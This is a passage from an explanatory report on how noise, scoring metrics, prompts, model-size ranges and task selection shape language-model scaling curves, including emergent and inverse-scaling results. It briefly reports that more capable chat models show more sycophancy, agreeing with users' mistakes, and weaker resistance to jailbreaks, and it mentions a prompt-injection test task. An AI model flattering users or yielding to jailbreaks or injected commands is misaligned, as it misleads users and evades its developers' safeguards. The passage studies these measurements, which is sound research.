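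Wang checked the same issue by treating pairs of training seeds as different models. If sampling error explained all the differences, about 5% of pairs should differ significantly. The share was higher on Natural Questions and lower on HellaSwag, so an error bar based on items alone is adequate for some benchmarks and too narrow for others.

Other projects have found larger effects:

- **At 1 billion parameters:** Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained three seeds for each of 25 datasets and found standard deviations of up to 2 points between runs, for some datasets on most tasks.
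- **With the data order fixed:** *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences between 1.3-billion-parameter models even when only their initial values vary, although HellaSwag is fairly stable.
- **After fine-tuning:** In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which adapts an existing model, variation between runs was about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-item test.

Averages over many tasks vary much less than scores on single tasks. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) trained three versions of a 1.6-billion-parameter model that shared the first 90% of their training. Their scores on CommonsenseQA ranged from 63.1% to 64.8%, but their ten-task averages ranged only from 55.5% to 55.7%. At 3 billion parameters, in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the average over tasks varied by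 half a point across three seeds, while the measured effect of a training method on a grammar test changed sign, from −0.3 to +0.9 points. Counts that label each task separately, like those for BIG-bench and the 46 tasks, use the noisier single-task scores.

Repeating a large training run is usually too expensive, so in *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) estimated noise from the checkpoints that developers save during training anyway. A 1-billion-parameter model's score on the harder part of ARC varied over a range of 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints, when training had almost finished. The team also trained ten models with different initial values and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between late checkpoints also varied a lot between these runs (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). A developer can therefore use a single run to learn which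 benchmarks are noisy.

Their noise figure is the standard deviation over the last checkpoints divided by the average score. For OLMo 2, a family of open models, it was:

| Benchmark | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| MMLU | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| BoolQ | 2.4% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| GSM8K | 15.3% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 2.4% |
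| MBPP (programming) | 25.1% | 7.5% | 5.7% | 4.7% |

These are percentages of the score, not percentage points. If a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 20% on GSM8K, its checkpoints would typically vary by about 3 points. The percentages fall with size partly because larger models score higher, which makes the same variation proportionally smaller. Even so, irregular curves on mathematics and programming tests are especially suspect when they come from small models.

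Heineman and colleagues compare this noise with a benchmark's signal, which is the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models trained with similar compute, divided by the group's average score. On HellaSwag at 1.5 billion parameters, the signal is 40 times the noise, while on MBPP it is slightly smaller than the noise. A high ratio makes it easier to rank models of similar compute, but the ratio doesn't directly give the chance of a false dip between sizes, because that depends on how much the score changes with size.

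For some benchmarks, adding items beyond about 1,000 did little to improve the signal-to-noise ratio, because a longer test reduces sampling error but not necessarily variation between checkpoints. A 300-item subset of ARC Easy was less noisy than AutoBencher, an AI-generated test with about 30,000 items. BoolQ has low sampling error but high checkpoint noise, which may also have helped hide its trend in the DataDecide models.

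Noise also depends on training settings. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found that the variation in loss between seeds was up to three times as large with higher learning rates or smaller batches. Two model families with equally smooth true curves could therefore show quite different numbers of false dips.

### What it takes to detect a three-point reversal

Language researchers have long neglected statistical power, the probability that a study will detect a real effect. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, found that several tasks in GLUE, a popular benchmark suite at the time, had test sets too small to give most attempted comparisons with the best models adequate power.

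For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of items needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(A − B) / δ²,

where δ is the true difference between the models. The constant 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms and 0.84 sets the power. For a fall of 3 points, δ is 0.03, and the answer depends on how strongly the two models' results are related:

| Assumption | Var(A − B) | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
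| Different questions, accuracy near 50% | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| Same questions, Wang's rule | 0.25 | 2,200 |
| Miller's example | 0.11 | 969 |

Miller's example assumes that the tester can see the probability the model gives to the right answer, which removes prediction noise. When models write out their answers, averaging several attempts at each question reduces this noise. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one attempt to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. The improvement is limited because repeated attempts don't reduce the noise that comes from the choice of questions.

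A difference of a given number of percentage points is hardest to detect when accuracy is near 50%, where variance is highest. Rare behaviours have less variance, but the differences of interest are also smaller. To detect a drop from 1% to 0.5% in a model's rate of unsafe answers with 80% power, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) points out that on the AIME 2024 mathematics test, which has only 30 items, one extra correct answer moves the score by about 3 points.

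Variation between training runs adds a second term. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of τ points, and the developer trains s seeds at each size, then near 50% accuracy

SE² ≈ 2,500/n + 2τ²/s

in squared percentage points. A 3-point fall is detectable with 80% power if the standard error is at most 3 / 2.80 = 1.07 points. The table gives the number of seeds per size that this requires:

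| Items | Runs vary by 0.5 points | By 1 point | By 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 4 | 14 | 55 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 4 | 13 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

These numbers are somewhat conservative because the two terms overlap. Some of the variation between runs is chance success and failure on individual items, which Wang's rule already includes.

These seed counts also apply only if the researcher chose the two sizes before seeing the scores. If the researcher instead tests all four steps of a five-size curve, Bonferroni's method lowers the significance level to 1.25% per step. With 5,000 items, the number of seeds needed then rises from one to two if runs vary by half a point, and from four to seven if they vary by one point.

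To catch dips that cover a threefold range of model size, neighboring sizes should be no more than about threefold apart. Five sizes spaced this way span a factor of 81. A reasonable standard for finding a 3-point reversal somewhere on a curve is therefore five sizes, 5,000 independent items and two to seven seeds per size, depending on the benchmark. Confirming a U shape takes more than this, because both the fall and the later rise have to pass the test.

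HellaSwag and MMLU have enough items for this, and on the figures above, their scores vary little enough between runs that one run per model size could settle a comparison chosen in advance. Most of the tasks behind the published counts have far fewer items. Even with no variation between runs, the 103 items in *Conceptual combinations* could reliably reveal only a fall of about 14 points or more near 50% accuracy. A 3-point fall on such a task is a reason to run a larger test, but it shouldn't yet count as a reversal.

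## How the metric, the prompt and the measure of scale change a curve

Even without noise, the shape of a scaling curve depends on the scoring rule, the prompt and the measure of scale on the horizontal axis. The same answers from the same models can produce a smooth rise under one scoring rule and a sudden jump under another. Some of these choices only bend a rising curve, which changes how many tasks look emergent, but others can turn a rise into a fall.

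### From a steady rise to a jump

Many tasks that require a written answer use exact match, which gives a point only if the whole answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability p^L. For ten-token answers, five invented models would score as follows:

| Model | Tokens right | Wrong tokens per answer | Exact match |
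|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 5 | 90% | 1 | 34.9% |

Each model gets one more token right than the one before, but most of the gain in exact match comes at the last step. On a 100-item test, the first model would score zero 91% of the time and the second 55% of the time, so their progress would often not show up in the scores.

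Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that effects like this one may account for the emergent abilities reported until then. In their illustration, the loss on each token falls as a power of the model's size N. Then p = exp(−(c/N)^a), where c and a are positive constants, and

exact match ≈ exp(−L(c/N)^a).

On a logarithmic axis, lengthening an answer from one token to L tokens moves the whole curve towards larger models by a factor of L^(1/a), without making it steeper. If a were 0.5, reaching the same score on a ten-token answer as on a one-token answer would take a model 100 times as large. A model family can therefore show a steady rise in single-token accuracy but only the flat start of the curve for long answers, perhaps with one point where the score begins to rise.

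"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric can produce sudden jumps in scores, using four GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Exact match jumped as the models grew when the answer had four or five digits. The improvement became smooth when the same outputs were scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. The paper concedes that tokens aren't independent, but exact match still fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as it would if they were.

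Researchers also produced apparent emergence deliberately by changing the metric. In small networks that compress and rebuild images, the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Counting the images with an error below a fixed cutoff instead made the ability seem to appear suddenly.

On any single item, exact match can't fall while p rises, so this mechanism makes smooth curves look emergent without creating reversals. Across several items, however, average exact match can fall while average token accuracy rises. Suppose a model gets 90% of tokens right on one five-token item and 10% on another, while a larger model gets 60% right on both. Average token accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, but the expected exact-match score drops from 29.5% to 7.8%.

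### The base rate behind the 92%

BIG-bench's tasks use 39 different preferred metrics. Using the hand-made labels from the BIG-bench tally, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found that over 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under just two of these metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option.

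This would be strong evidence if few tasks used those two metrics, but the paper doesn't give the number of tasks per metric. If a share b of all tasks uses them, emergence is (0.92/b) ÷ (0.08/(1 − b)) times as common under them as under the other 37:

| Share of tasks using the two metrics | Emergence under them, relative to the rest |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11.5 times as common |
| 80% | 2.9 times as common |
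| 92% | Equally common |
| 97% | About a third as common |

The true share is probably high. Many of the other metrics have names like "gender minority bias score" and seem to belong to a single task each. Ye and colleagues also kept 134 tasks in their dataset even though they allowed only three standard metrics. The 92% may therefore mostly reflect how BIG-bench's contributors chose to score their tasks.

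Changing the metric while keeping the task and the model outputs fixed is a better test, because it needs no base rate. The researchers did this for tasks on which LaMDA was emergent under multiple-choice grade, and the jumps disappeared when they switched to the Brier score. That score adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the ideal probabilities (100% for the right option and zero for the others). The test covers only one model family, because the outputs of the others were not public.

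### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Wei and colleagues had already examined this question in an appendix to their survey, using six tasks that were emergent with LaMDA. Models with up to 27 billion parameters scored close to chance on all six, yet their loss on the correct answers was already falling. This supports the view that coarse metrics hide progress. But on the three tasks that required written answers, the loss curve also bent at the model size where the score began to rise sharply, so the scoring rule was probably not the only cause. The loss also gave no advance sign of where the jump would come.

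The appendix also reports that scores on three generative tasks jumped under every metric BIG-bench provides for them, including several that give partial credit. Wei and colleagues conclude that exact-match scoring does not fully explain emergence.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo have a partial answer. In their simulations, one of the partial-credit metrics, a version of ROUGE, drops sharply when the error rate per token rises only from 5% to 10%, so a metric can give partial credit and still exaggerate small changes. Scoring the three tasks by token edit distance would test the disagreement more directly.

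Together, the two papers show that some of BIG-bench's 67 emergent labels depend on the metric, but they don't show how many. The jump still matters for some purposes. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so someone who needs correct sums would see a sudden improvement even if the number of wrong digits had been falling steadily.

### How the right answer can gain probability and still lose

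Multiple-choice accuracy is more troublesome, because it can fall while the model gets better at predicting the right answer. Testers often compute it in four steps:

1. The model assigns a log-likelihood to the text of each option.
2. Exponentiating this gives the option's probability among all the ways the text could continue.
3. Dividing by the total for the options on offer gives each option's share.
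4. The model gets the point if the right option has the largest share.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five model families on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured how strongly the score correlated with training compute across the models in a family. On the harder part of ARC, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-likelihood of the right answer. This fell to about 40% when the score was the right answer's share of the total probability given to the answer choices, and accuracy correlated with compute even less. Other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

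Most of the damage occurs at the third step, where the wrong options enter the calculation. In this invented question, the right answer's probability and share both rise with every increase in size:

| Model | Right answer | Wrong option 1 | Wrong option 2 | Wrong option 3 | Right answer's share | Point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 33% | Yes |
| Medium | 3.0% | 4.0% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 40% | No |
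| Large | 9.0% | 5.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 60% | Yes |

The medium model loses the point because one wrong option gets most of the remaining probability. Judged by accuracy alone, the curve would look U-shaped. With four options, a model that gives the correct one more than 50% of the probability always earns the point, and a model that gives it less than 25% never does. Between those values, the result depends on how the rest is spread over the wrong options.

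In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) tested Meta's OPT models on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench. Larger models assigned more probability to the wrong options as well as to the right ones. Accuracy improved because the gap between the two eventually widened.

Averaging over many questions doesn't reliably remove the problem. If the shifts on different questions were unrelated, gains on some would offset losses on others. But accuracy on the whole task can fall when mid-sized models give the same kind of wrong answer to many questions, as on NeQA, where models ignore the word "not".

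The Brier score doesn't solve this either, because it also depends on the wrong options. Switching from the right answer's share to the Brier score left the correlations with compute almost unchanged. The Brier score smoothed out sudden jumps in the earlier LaMDA results, but it did not make scores on individual questions easier to predict in the later paper. The three researchers behind the LaMDA finding also worked on that paper.

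### Opposite curves in one average

A flat average can also conceal reversals, as in the MMLU results of Wu and Lo. An invented four-option task with 50 easy and 50 hard questions shows how opposite curves can cancel:

| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| 2 | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| 3 | 32% | 18% | 25% |
| 4 | 55% | 35% | 45% |
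| 5 (largest) | 80% | 60% | 70% |

Counted as a whole, this task would be labeled emergent, with no reversal, but if its two halves were counted separately, both would show a reversal.

One easy MMLU question asks which of four foods comes from cacao seeds. Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data in the same order, gave "chocolate" a share of 37% at 70 million parameters, 71% at 160 million and 32% at 1 billion. A hard question asks in which direction heat does *not* flow. The smaller models gave an average share of 18% to the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy", and 29% to the option that would be correct without the "not".

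Wu and Lo found some version of this pattern on six emergent tasks, though it was very mild on one. It did not appear on three tasks where accuracy improves steadily, including ARC and HellaSwag. Cancelling curves may therefore be a feature of tasks whose averages start out flat, in which case smooth averages don't necessarily hide them too.

The falls also depend on the metric. Wu and Lo's main score is −(1 − s)², where s is the right answer's share of the total probability the model gives to the options. When they used the right answer's raw probability instead, the falls disappeared on two of the three tasks they checked, arithmetic and Persian question-answering. On those tasks, the larger models were no worse at predicting the right answer, but they gave the wrong options a larger share of the probability, as in the invented question above.

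Wu and Lo's method of sorting the questions may exaggerate the pattern. They defined difficulty by the average score of all models below the size where accuracy starts to rise sharply, and then plotted the same models. If those models favoured the right answer to a question by luck, it counted as easy, which widens the gap between easy and hard questions in that size range only. As with Hakim's problems, using different models for sorting and plotting would avoid this. Sorting is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the same procedure produced no such pattern on the three tasks where scores improved steadily.

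### Prompts that help only large models

A task's curve can also change with the wording of the prompt. Chain-of-thought prompting leads a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Wei and colleagues tested LaMDA models on mathematical word problems and report that this method beat ordinary prompting only in those with at least 68 billion parameters. In smaller ones, it made no difference or lowered scores.

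The size at which such techniques start to help varies widely:

| Technique | Task | Smallest model it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to write out its working | Eight-digit addition | LaMDA, 40 million parameters |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | StrategyQA (questions that need several facts) | PaLM, 62 billion |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | Mathematical word problems | LaMDA, 68 billion |
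| Chain-of-thought prompt without worked examples | Reasoning | GPT-3, 175 billion |

A prompt that helps only the largest models raises the right-hand end of the curve, so a task with flat scores can become emergent and one with falling scores can turn upwards. In the vision-language study by Saxena and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning put the larger model clearly ahead in 101 of the 375 comparisons that the smaller one had led, although some of that change probably came from how the researchers had selected the comparisons.

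Adding worked examples to the prompt can also raise scores, but small gains may not last. GPT-3 scored at chance (50%) on Word in Context with one example and about 55% with several. Scale did not cause this gain, which disappeared on the official test set.

Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions can also make the curve steeper. In one experiment that Wei and colleagues describe, it lowered scores in models with up to 8 billion parameters and raised them only at around 100 billion. Another team later got the technique to work at 11 billion parameters with a different design.

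The label given to a curve's shape therefore applies to a task together with a particular prompt and way of preparing the models. The published counts usually use one prompt format per task, so they can't show how many labels would change under another format. Prompt changes also explain part of the dispute over the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks.

### Size, compute or perplexity

Xia and colleagues tested OPT models in six sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, at many points during training. This let them compare models of different sizes that had something else in common. They used the average accuracy over the 74 BIG-bench tasks, with two worked examples in each prompt:

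| What the models have in common | Which models score higher |
|---|---|
| Number of training tokens | Larger ones |
| Training compute | Smaller ones, except the 125-million-parameter model |
| Perplexity on unseen text | Neither, as the curves largely overlap |

The second row looks like inverse scaling because a larger model given the same compute trains on fewer tokens, so it is at an earlier stage of its training. If a researcher plotted the scores of models trained with equal compute against their parameter counts, the scores would fall, but this would not show that a fully trained larger model is worse.

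Perplexity avoids this problem, at least for models with the same training data and similar designs. Xia and colleagues warn that the relationship may be weaker between model families that differ in data or design. The relationship is also much cleaner for the average score than for single tasks, whose scores fluctuated considerably during training. Lourie and colleagues plotted individual tasks against pretraining loss, which ranks models in the same order as perplexity, and still judged most of the curves irregular.

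Some jumps also look less abrupt when models are measured during training. Xia and colleagues chose six tasks on which finished models improved suddenly at some size. Accuracy on these tasks rose steeply once perplexity dropped below 8, but the models reached their final scores gradually, through many intermediate values. Some emergent curves may therefore look sharp because of the wide gaps between finished models.

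In other families the choice between compute and perplexity makes little difference. Wei and colleagues plotted MMLU scores for Gopher and Chinchilla against both and got similar curves, because the two measures happened to move together. They expect this to change with new designs, such as models that look up text in a database and so need less compute to predict text well.

Two models with the same perplexity can differ on particular texts. Xia and colleagues tried to create texts that larger models would predict worse than smaller ones. They replaced between 20% and 100% of the words or word pieces with random ones, but larger models still predicted the altered texts better. They succeeded only by generating text with two models together, choosing words that the 125-million-parameter model gave a higher probability than the 30-billion-parameter model did. Perplexity on these texts rose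 with model size in both the OPT and GPT-Neo families.

Here, finding real falls in models' ability to predict text took deliberate effort. Multiple-choice accuracy can fall much more easily, because it drops whenever a single wrong option gains probability fast enough to overtake the right one. So a fall in accuracy is weak evidence that a larger model has become worse at predicting the right answers.

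### Longer reasoning is a separate axis

Recent models often reason at length before they answer, and developers can lengthen or shorten this reasoning without changing the model. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which accuracy falls as the reasoning gets longer. In one task, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are.

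The researchers varied the length of the model's reasoning in two ways. In the controlled runs, the prompt set a reasoning budget. In the natural runs, the model answered each question five times, and the researchers ranked the answers from shortest to longest. On the fruit-counting task, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% in both kinds of run as its reasoning got longer. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30%, but only in the natural runs.

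The natural runs can't show that long reasoning causes the errors, because a model may write more when it is already getting a problem wrong. The controlled runs are better evidence of cause and effect, and in those runs the falls in score were generally less consistent across models. On a set of logic puzzles, for example, Claude Opus 4 improved, got worse and then recovered as its reasoning budget grew.

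Adding worked examples to the prompt almost entirely removed one of the falls in score. The task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. When the prompt included 8 or 16 students with their actual grades, its predictions stayed closely tied to study hours at every reasoning length.

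These results don't show how common such falls are, because Gema and colleagues designed the tasks to produce them. On four standard arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high as reasoning got longer. Accuracy also declined little with longer reasoning on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, on which larger models had done worse. Scores therefore seem to fall with model size and with reasoning length for different reasons, and the two kinds of fall should be counted separately.

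Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, looked for similar losses on existing benchmarks. They cut off a model's reasoning after each step and made it answer, mostly using models that read images as well as text. On 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of questions with free-form answers, the model had the right answer at some point but finished with a wrong one. Some of these early answers were probably lucky, since a model that reasons in twenty steps has twenty chances to guess correctly. The researchers reply that luck should matter most on multiple-choice questions, where the rate was lower.

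A model can also lose some correct answers as it reasons and still score much higher overall. On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, a model called R1-VL scored 26.2% when it answered immediately and 52.8% after reasoning. If it had always stopped at its first correct answer, it would have scored 68.5%. The best stopping point also varies by question. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that extra reasoning starts to do harm at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones.

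Comparing reasoning models of different sizes at their default settings can mix the effects of size and reasoning length. If the larger model reasons for longer and scores lower, its size or the extra reasoning could be the cause. Testing both models at several reasoning budgets would help separate the two effects.

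## How the choice of tasks moves the rate

The rate is an average over the tasks chosen for a suite, so changing the tasks can change the rate even if no model's score changes. Suppose larger models do worse than smaller ones on 1% of ability tests and on 40% of behaviour tests, which measure things like bias or flattery. A suite with 190 ability tests and 10 behaviour tests would have a rate of about 3%. Adding 30 behaviour tests would raise it to almost 8%.

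The published examples of falling scores come from three groups of tasks. General suites such as BIG-bench and HELM include tasks chosen for many reasons, and scores fall overall on few of them. The Inverse Scaling Prize collected tasks because scores on them fall. Behaviour tests measure what a model tends to do, such as repeating a stereotype, agreeing with a user's mistake or helping with a harmful request. The groups overlap. Four of the five falling tasks on BIG-bench measure social bias, and without those four, BIG-bench's rate of falling tasks would be 1 in 206, or 0.5%.

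### Eleven winners from 99 entries

According to *Bigger, Not Necessarily Better* in Communications of the ACM, the contest's organisers wanted to study inverse scaling but had trouble finding examples. This is weak evidence that tasks showing inverse scaling are uncommon, or at least hard to think of.

Entrants had to submit at least 300 test items, a plot of how GPT-3 models scored on them, and an argument for why the task mattered. The organisers then ran the entries on unreleased models from Anthropic and DeepMind to catch tasks that exploited quirks of GPT-3. McKenzie and colleagues point out that easy true-or-false questions with the labels swapped would almost certainly show inverse scaling, so the organisers also paid people to answer a sample of items from each winning task. On the eleven winners, people agreed with the answer key at least 98% of the time.

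The first round had four winners from 50 entries, and the second had seven from 49. All eleven received third prizes. The organisers awarded no first or second prizes, largely because entrants hadn't shown convincingly that failing their tasks would cause real-world harm.

The share of entries that won, 11 of 99 or 11%, is not a useful estimate of how often scores fall as models grow. The judges also considered a task's importance and novelty, so an entry could show a clear fall and still lose. The denominator is a problem too, because entrants picked ideas that looked promising on GPT-3 and nobody recorded the ones they dropped. If entrants tried 20 ideas for every one they submitted, the winners came from 1,980 tasks and the rate would be 0.6%. Entrants could also improve a first-round task and resubmit it, so there may have been fewer than 99 distinct tasks.

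### Curves cut off by a limited range

In a paper separate from their survey of emergence, Wei and colleagues tested PaLM on the eleven winning tasks. The largest version of PaLM was trained with more than four times the compute of any model in the contest. In the result published in 2023, four tasks had inverse curves, six had U-shaped curves and one had a rising curve. The table shows the result for each task as percent accuracy, except for Prompt Injection, which is measured by loss, so lower is better.

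| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Published label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA (answer questions containing "not") | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap (give a famous quote a new ending) | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs (round to significant figures) | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
| Modus Tollens (judge a valid argument) | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
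| Hindsight Neglect (judge a bet by its odds, not its result) | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
| Resisting Correction (repeat a sentence, errors included) | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
| Redefine (use a symbol's new meaning) | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Inverse |
| Into the Unknown (pick the more informative fact) | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Inverse |
| Pattern Match Suppression (break a repeating pattern) | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Inverse |
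| Prompt Injection (ignore a command in the input) | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | Inverse |
| Repetitive Algebra (solve an equation after repetitive examples) | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Rises |

Three of the six U-shapes depend on the largest model. If testing had stopped at 62 billion parameters, NeQA, Memo Trap and Sig Figs would have ended at their lowest scores, and seven of the eleven tasks would probably have counted as inverse scaling. The other three U-shapes, on Modus Tollens, Hindsight Neglect and Resisting Correction, depend on the smallest model, because scores on these tasks only rise between 8 and 540 billion parameters.

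A count over a limited range of model scale can't distinguish scores that keep falling from scores that fall and later recover. It can also miss a decline that follows early improvement. In several model families, scores on the Prompt Injection task improved up to about 10²¹ training operations and then got worse, so a study that stopped there would have found only improvement. Families whose smallest model was already past that point showed only the decline.

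The labels also involve some judgement. Only Redefine gets worse at every step. Prompt Injection is labelled "inverse" although the largest model recovers about a quarter of the drop in score, while Memo Trap, where it recovers about two fifths, is labelled "U-shaped". Comparing only the smallest and largest models would give a less encouraging result than the published one, because the largest does worse than the smallest on eight of the eleven tasks.

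Some of the recovery may come from something about PaLM other than its size. On Modus Tollens, PaLM's 62-billion-parameter model had already recovered to 57.7%, although it used only about half as much compute as the largest Gopher and Chinchilla models, which scored close to zero. The smallest PaLM model is also an awkward starting point, because it trained on 40 billion tokens and the others on 780 billion. Its perfect score on Modus Tollens doesn't show that it could reason, because the right answer to every item is "Yes" and a model that always agrees gets 100%.

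McKenzie and colleagues later obtained GPT-4 results for five of the tasks. GPT-4 did well on Into the Unknown, which was still inverse on PaLM, but scored below every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap, which was U-shaped on PaLM. So a task's scaling label may not carry over to another model family, even when it is based on a wide range of model sizes.

### The dispute over prompts

The first version of the PaLM paper, from November 2022, covered the four tasks that had won the contest by then and reported U-shaped scaling on three. Ethan Perez, a contest organiser, objected that the paper had changed some of the prompts. Some tasks came with an added worked example, which is a strong hint about what to do. Another had fewer worked examples than in the contest, where misleading examples had made scores fall.

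Wei and colleagues reran the tests with the contest's own prompts, and the number of U-shaped tasks dropped from three to two. Perez accepted the new setup, which the published version uses for its main results.

The published paper reports the other prompts separately, which shows how much they matter:

| Prompt | Inverse | U-shaped | Flat | Rises | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contest's own | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
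| Plus a random worked example for each item | 0 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Plus the same worked example for every item | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plus one worked example with step-by-step reasoning | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

(The last row covers ten tasks, because Prompt Injection has no accuracy score.)

Wei and colleagues' conclusion that a single example turns every inverse task U-shaped or flat holds for the random examples but not quite for the fixed one. On Pattern Match Suppression, the largest model scored 24.4% with random examples but 0.2% with the fixed example, so the task stayed inverse with the fixed example. Some of the step-by-step results also look better than they are. Scores on Redefine now rise with model size, but partly because the reasoning format lowered the smaller models' scores.

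Worked examples do not reliably help in other model families. McKenzie and colleagues found that they improved the trends on most tasks but worsened the performance of every model tested this way on Sig Figs. In the PaLM family, by contrast, one example raised the largest model's score on that task from 59.9% to 74.2%.

Perez rightly objected that results from a new model can't show that an old trend has reversed if the test has changed too. But the original prompts aren't the only sensible ones, and some were chosen to mislead. If a developer can add an example to the prompt, it may matter little in practice that a task is labeled as inverse scaling.

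### Who decides what counts as worse

The number of reversals on a behaviour test depends on which behaviour someone decides to count as bad. Ability tests don't require this decision because models are scored against an answer key.

The largest available tally comes from Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, who examined whether safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability. They combined scores on 12 ability benchmarks into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then computed its rank correlation with each safety test. They oriented every test so that a higher score meant a safer model. A negative correlation therefore means that more capable models looked less safe. Sorting the language-model results in their tables by sign gives:

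| What the tests measure | Tests | Safer with capability | Less safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much people like the answers | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Knowledge of ethics | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful conduct in text games | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Social bias | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hard questions used in research on supervising AI | 2 | 2 | 0 |
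| Calibration | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Resistance to tricky or altered text | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Lack of hazardous knowledge | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **22** | **13** | **9** |

For calibration, the correlation is with accuracy on MMLU and not with the capability score.

Nine of 22 is 41%, far above any rate from a general suite, partly because three of the nine are tests of hazardous knowledge. These are ordinary multiple-choice exams in biology, chemistry and computer security, but they are scored in reverse, so larger models get worse safety scores because they know more. If the tests were scored as exams, all three would show improvement, and the rate would fall to six of 22, or 27%.

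The list also contains ability tests that move the rate in the opposite direction. The two "hard question" sets are GPQA, a graduate-level science exam, and a reading test. Keeping only the eight tests of bias, game conduct, sycophancy and jailbreaks would give a rate of 75%. All of these figures come from the same models and answers.

Several of the correlations are also weak. With 26 models, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.39 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. Apart from hazardous knowledge, only sycophancy (−0.67), game conduct (−0.50) and one kind of jailbreak (−0.43) meet that threshold. Ren and colleagues also report correlations with training compute, a more direct measure of scale, for the 21 models whose compute they could estimate. There, sycophancy is the only negative correlation outside hazardous knowledge that remains significant.

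These correlations compare models from different developers, so they don't count reversals within a family. If a developer trains its models hard to refuse harmful requests, those models will do well on jailbreak tests at any size. If the most capable models come from less cautious developers, the correlation will be negative even if larger models are safer within every family.

### One benchmark, two directions

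The choice of score alone can determine whether results rise or fall with capability. On BBQ, a bias benchmark, capability correlated at −0.37 with scores on the ambiguous questions and at 0.77 with scores on the unambiguous ones. Ren and colleagues criticise developers for reporting the unambiguous score as a safety result, since those questions mostly test reading comprehension.

Calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, has the same problem. The Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy. For a yes-or-no prediction made with confidence c and correct a share a of the time, it is

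(a − c)² + a(1 − a).

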